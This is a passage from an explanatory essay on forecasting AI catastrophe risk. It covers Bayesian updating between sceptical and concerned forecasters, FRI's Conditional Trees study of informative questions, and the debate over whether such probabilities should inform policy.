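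Bayes' rule helps explain why the gap persists. For one observation to move a sceptic from 0.12 to 20 percent, it would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. A trend in ordinary harms could hardly be that informative. Suppose harms fell, and two people agreed that this fall was twice as likely without a coming catastrophe. The one who started at 20 percent should drop to about 11 percent and the one who started at 0.12 percent to 0.06 percent, so they would still disagree greatly about the risk.

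The groups were closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause human extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous. A trend over two or three years is weak evidence about that timing unless it also shows how quickly the relevant abilities are growing.

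FRI tried another way to find informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters about events that would change their view of the risk, and wrote 75 questions from their answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and the risk of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much the forecasters could expect to learn from the answer to each question. The questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

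A simple version of this measure is how much an analyst expects, on average, to change an estimate after learning the answer. In the worked example, the expected change is 2.4 percentage points when ordinary harms and catastrophes share causes, and 0.4 when their causes overlap only slightly. By this measure, learning about the first trend would be six times as useful as learning about the second, even though the number of harms fell by the same amount in both.

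The result warrants some caution because only eight people made the conditional forecasts. It measures how much they expected to change their minds, and they could be wrong about which events matter. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened part of the exercise to the public. It combines the question of whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100 with four of the most informative nearer-term questions.

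FRI now also runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters who make predictions about AI progress. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, questions the same people repeatedly. If a forecaster says in advance that some event would double their estimate, researchers can check whether it does after the event. A forecaster whose estimate changed as predicted would be consistent, though not necessarily right about the risk. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director says one reason to collect such forecasts is to track how beliefs change.

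### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI because putting a number on the risk makes speculation look like measurement. They also doubt that a good forecasting record on ordinary questions shows skill at judging rare, unprecedented events.

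Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 0.1 percent chance, and none happens. The chance of that outcome was 37 percent if the first forecaster was right and 90 percent if the second was, so it favours the second by only about 2.5 to 1. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to check, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to score them.

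Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who consistently predicts AI progress well. She also sees them as a complement to scenario planning and qualitative predictions. Probabilities also make disagreement easier to locate. When two people both call a catastrophe "unlikely", one may mean 1 in 5 and the other 1 in 1,000.

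Accountability works best for questions that can be answered within a few years. A forecaster might be excellent at predicting benchmark scores and still have no idea how likely a catastrophe is. Hickman's argument is therefore stronger for the near-term events in FRI's studies than for the final probability of extinction. It applies only partly to likelihood ratios, because later events can show whether harms fell but not how likely they were to fall in a world that ended in catastrophe.

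Unreliable estimates are no more useful for showing that AI is safe than for showing that it is dangerous. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.12 percent or 20 percent, a government can't be confident that it is too small to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Requiring companies to record break-ins and near misses by AI agents could meet that standard, since it would also improve ordinary security. A long pause in training stronger models would be much more costly, and a government considering one would have to judge how likely a catastrophe is, even if it never wrote down a number.
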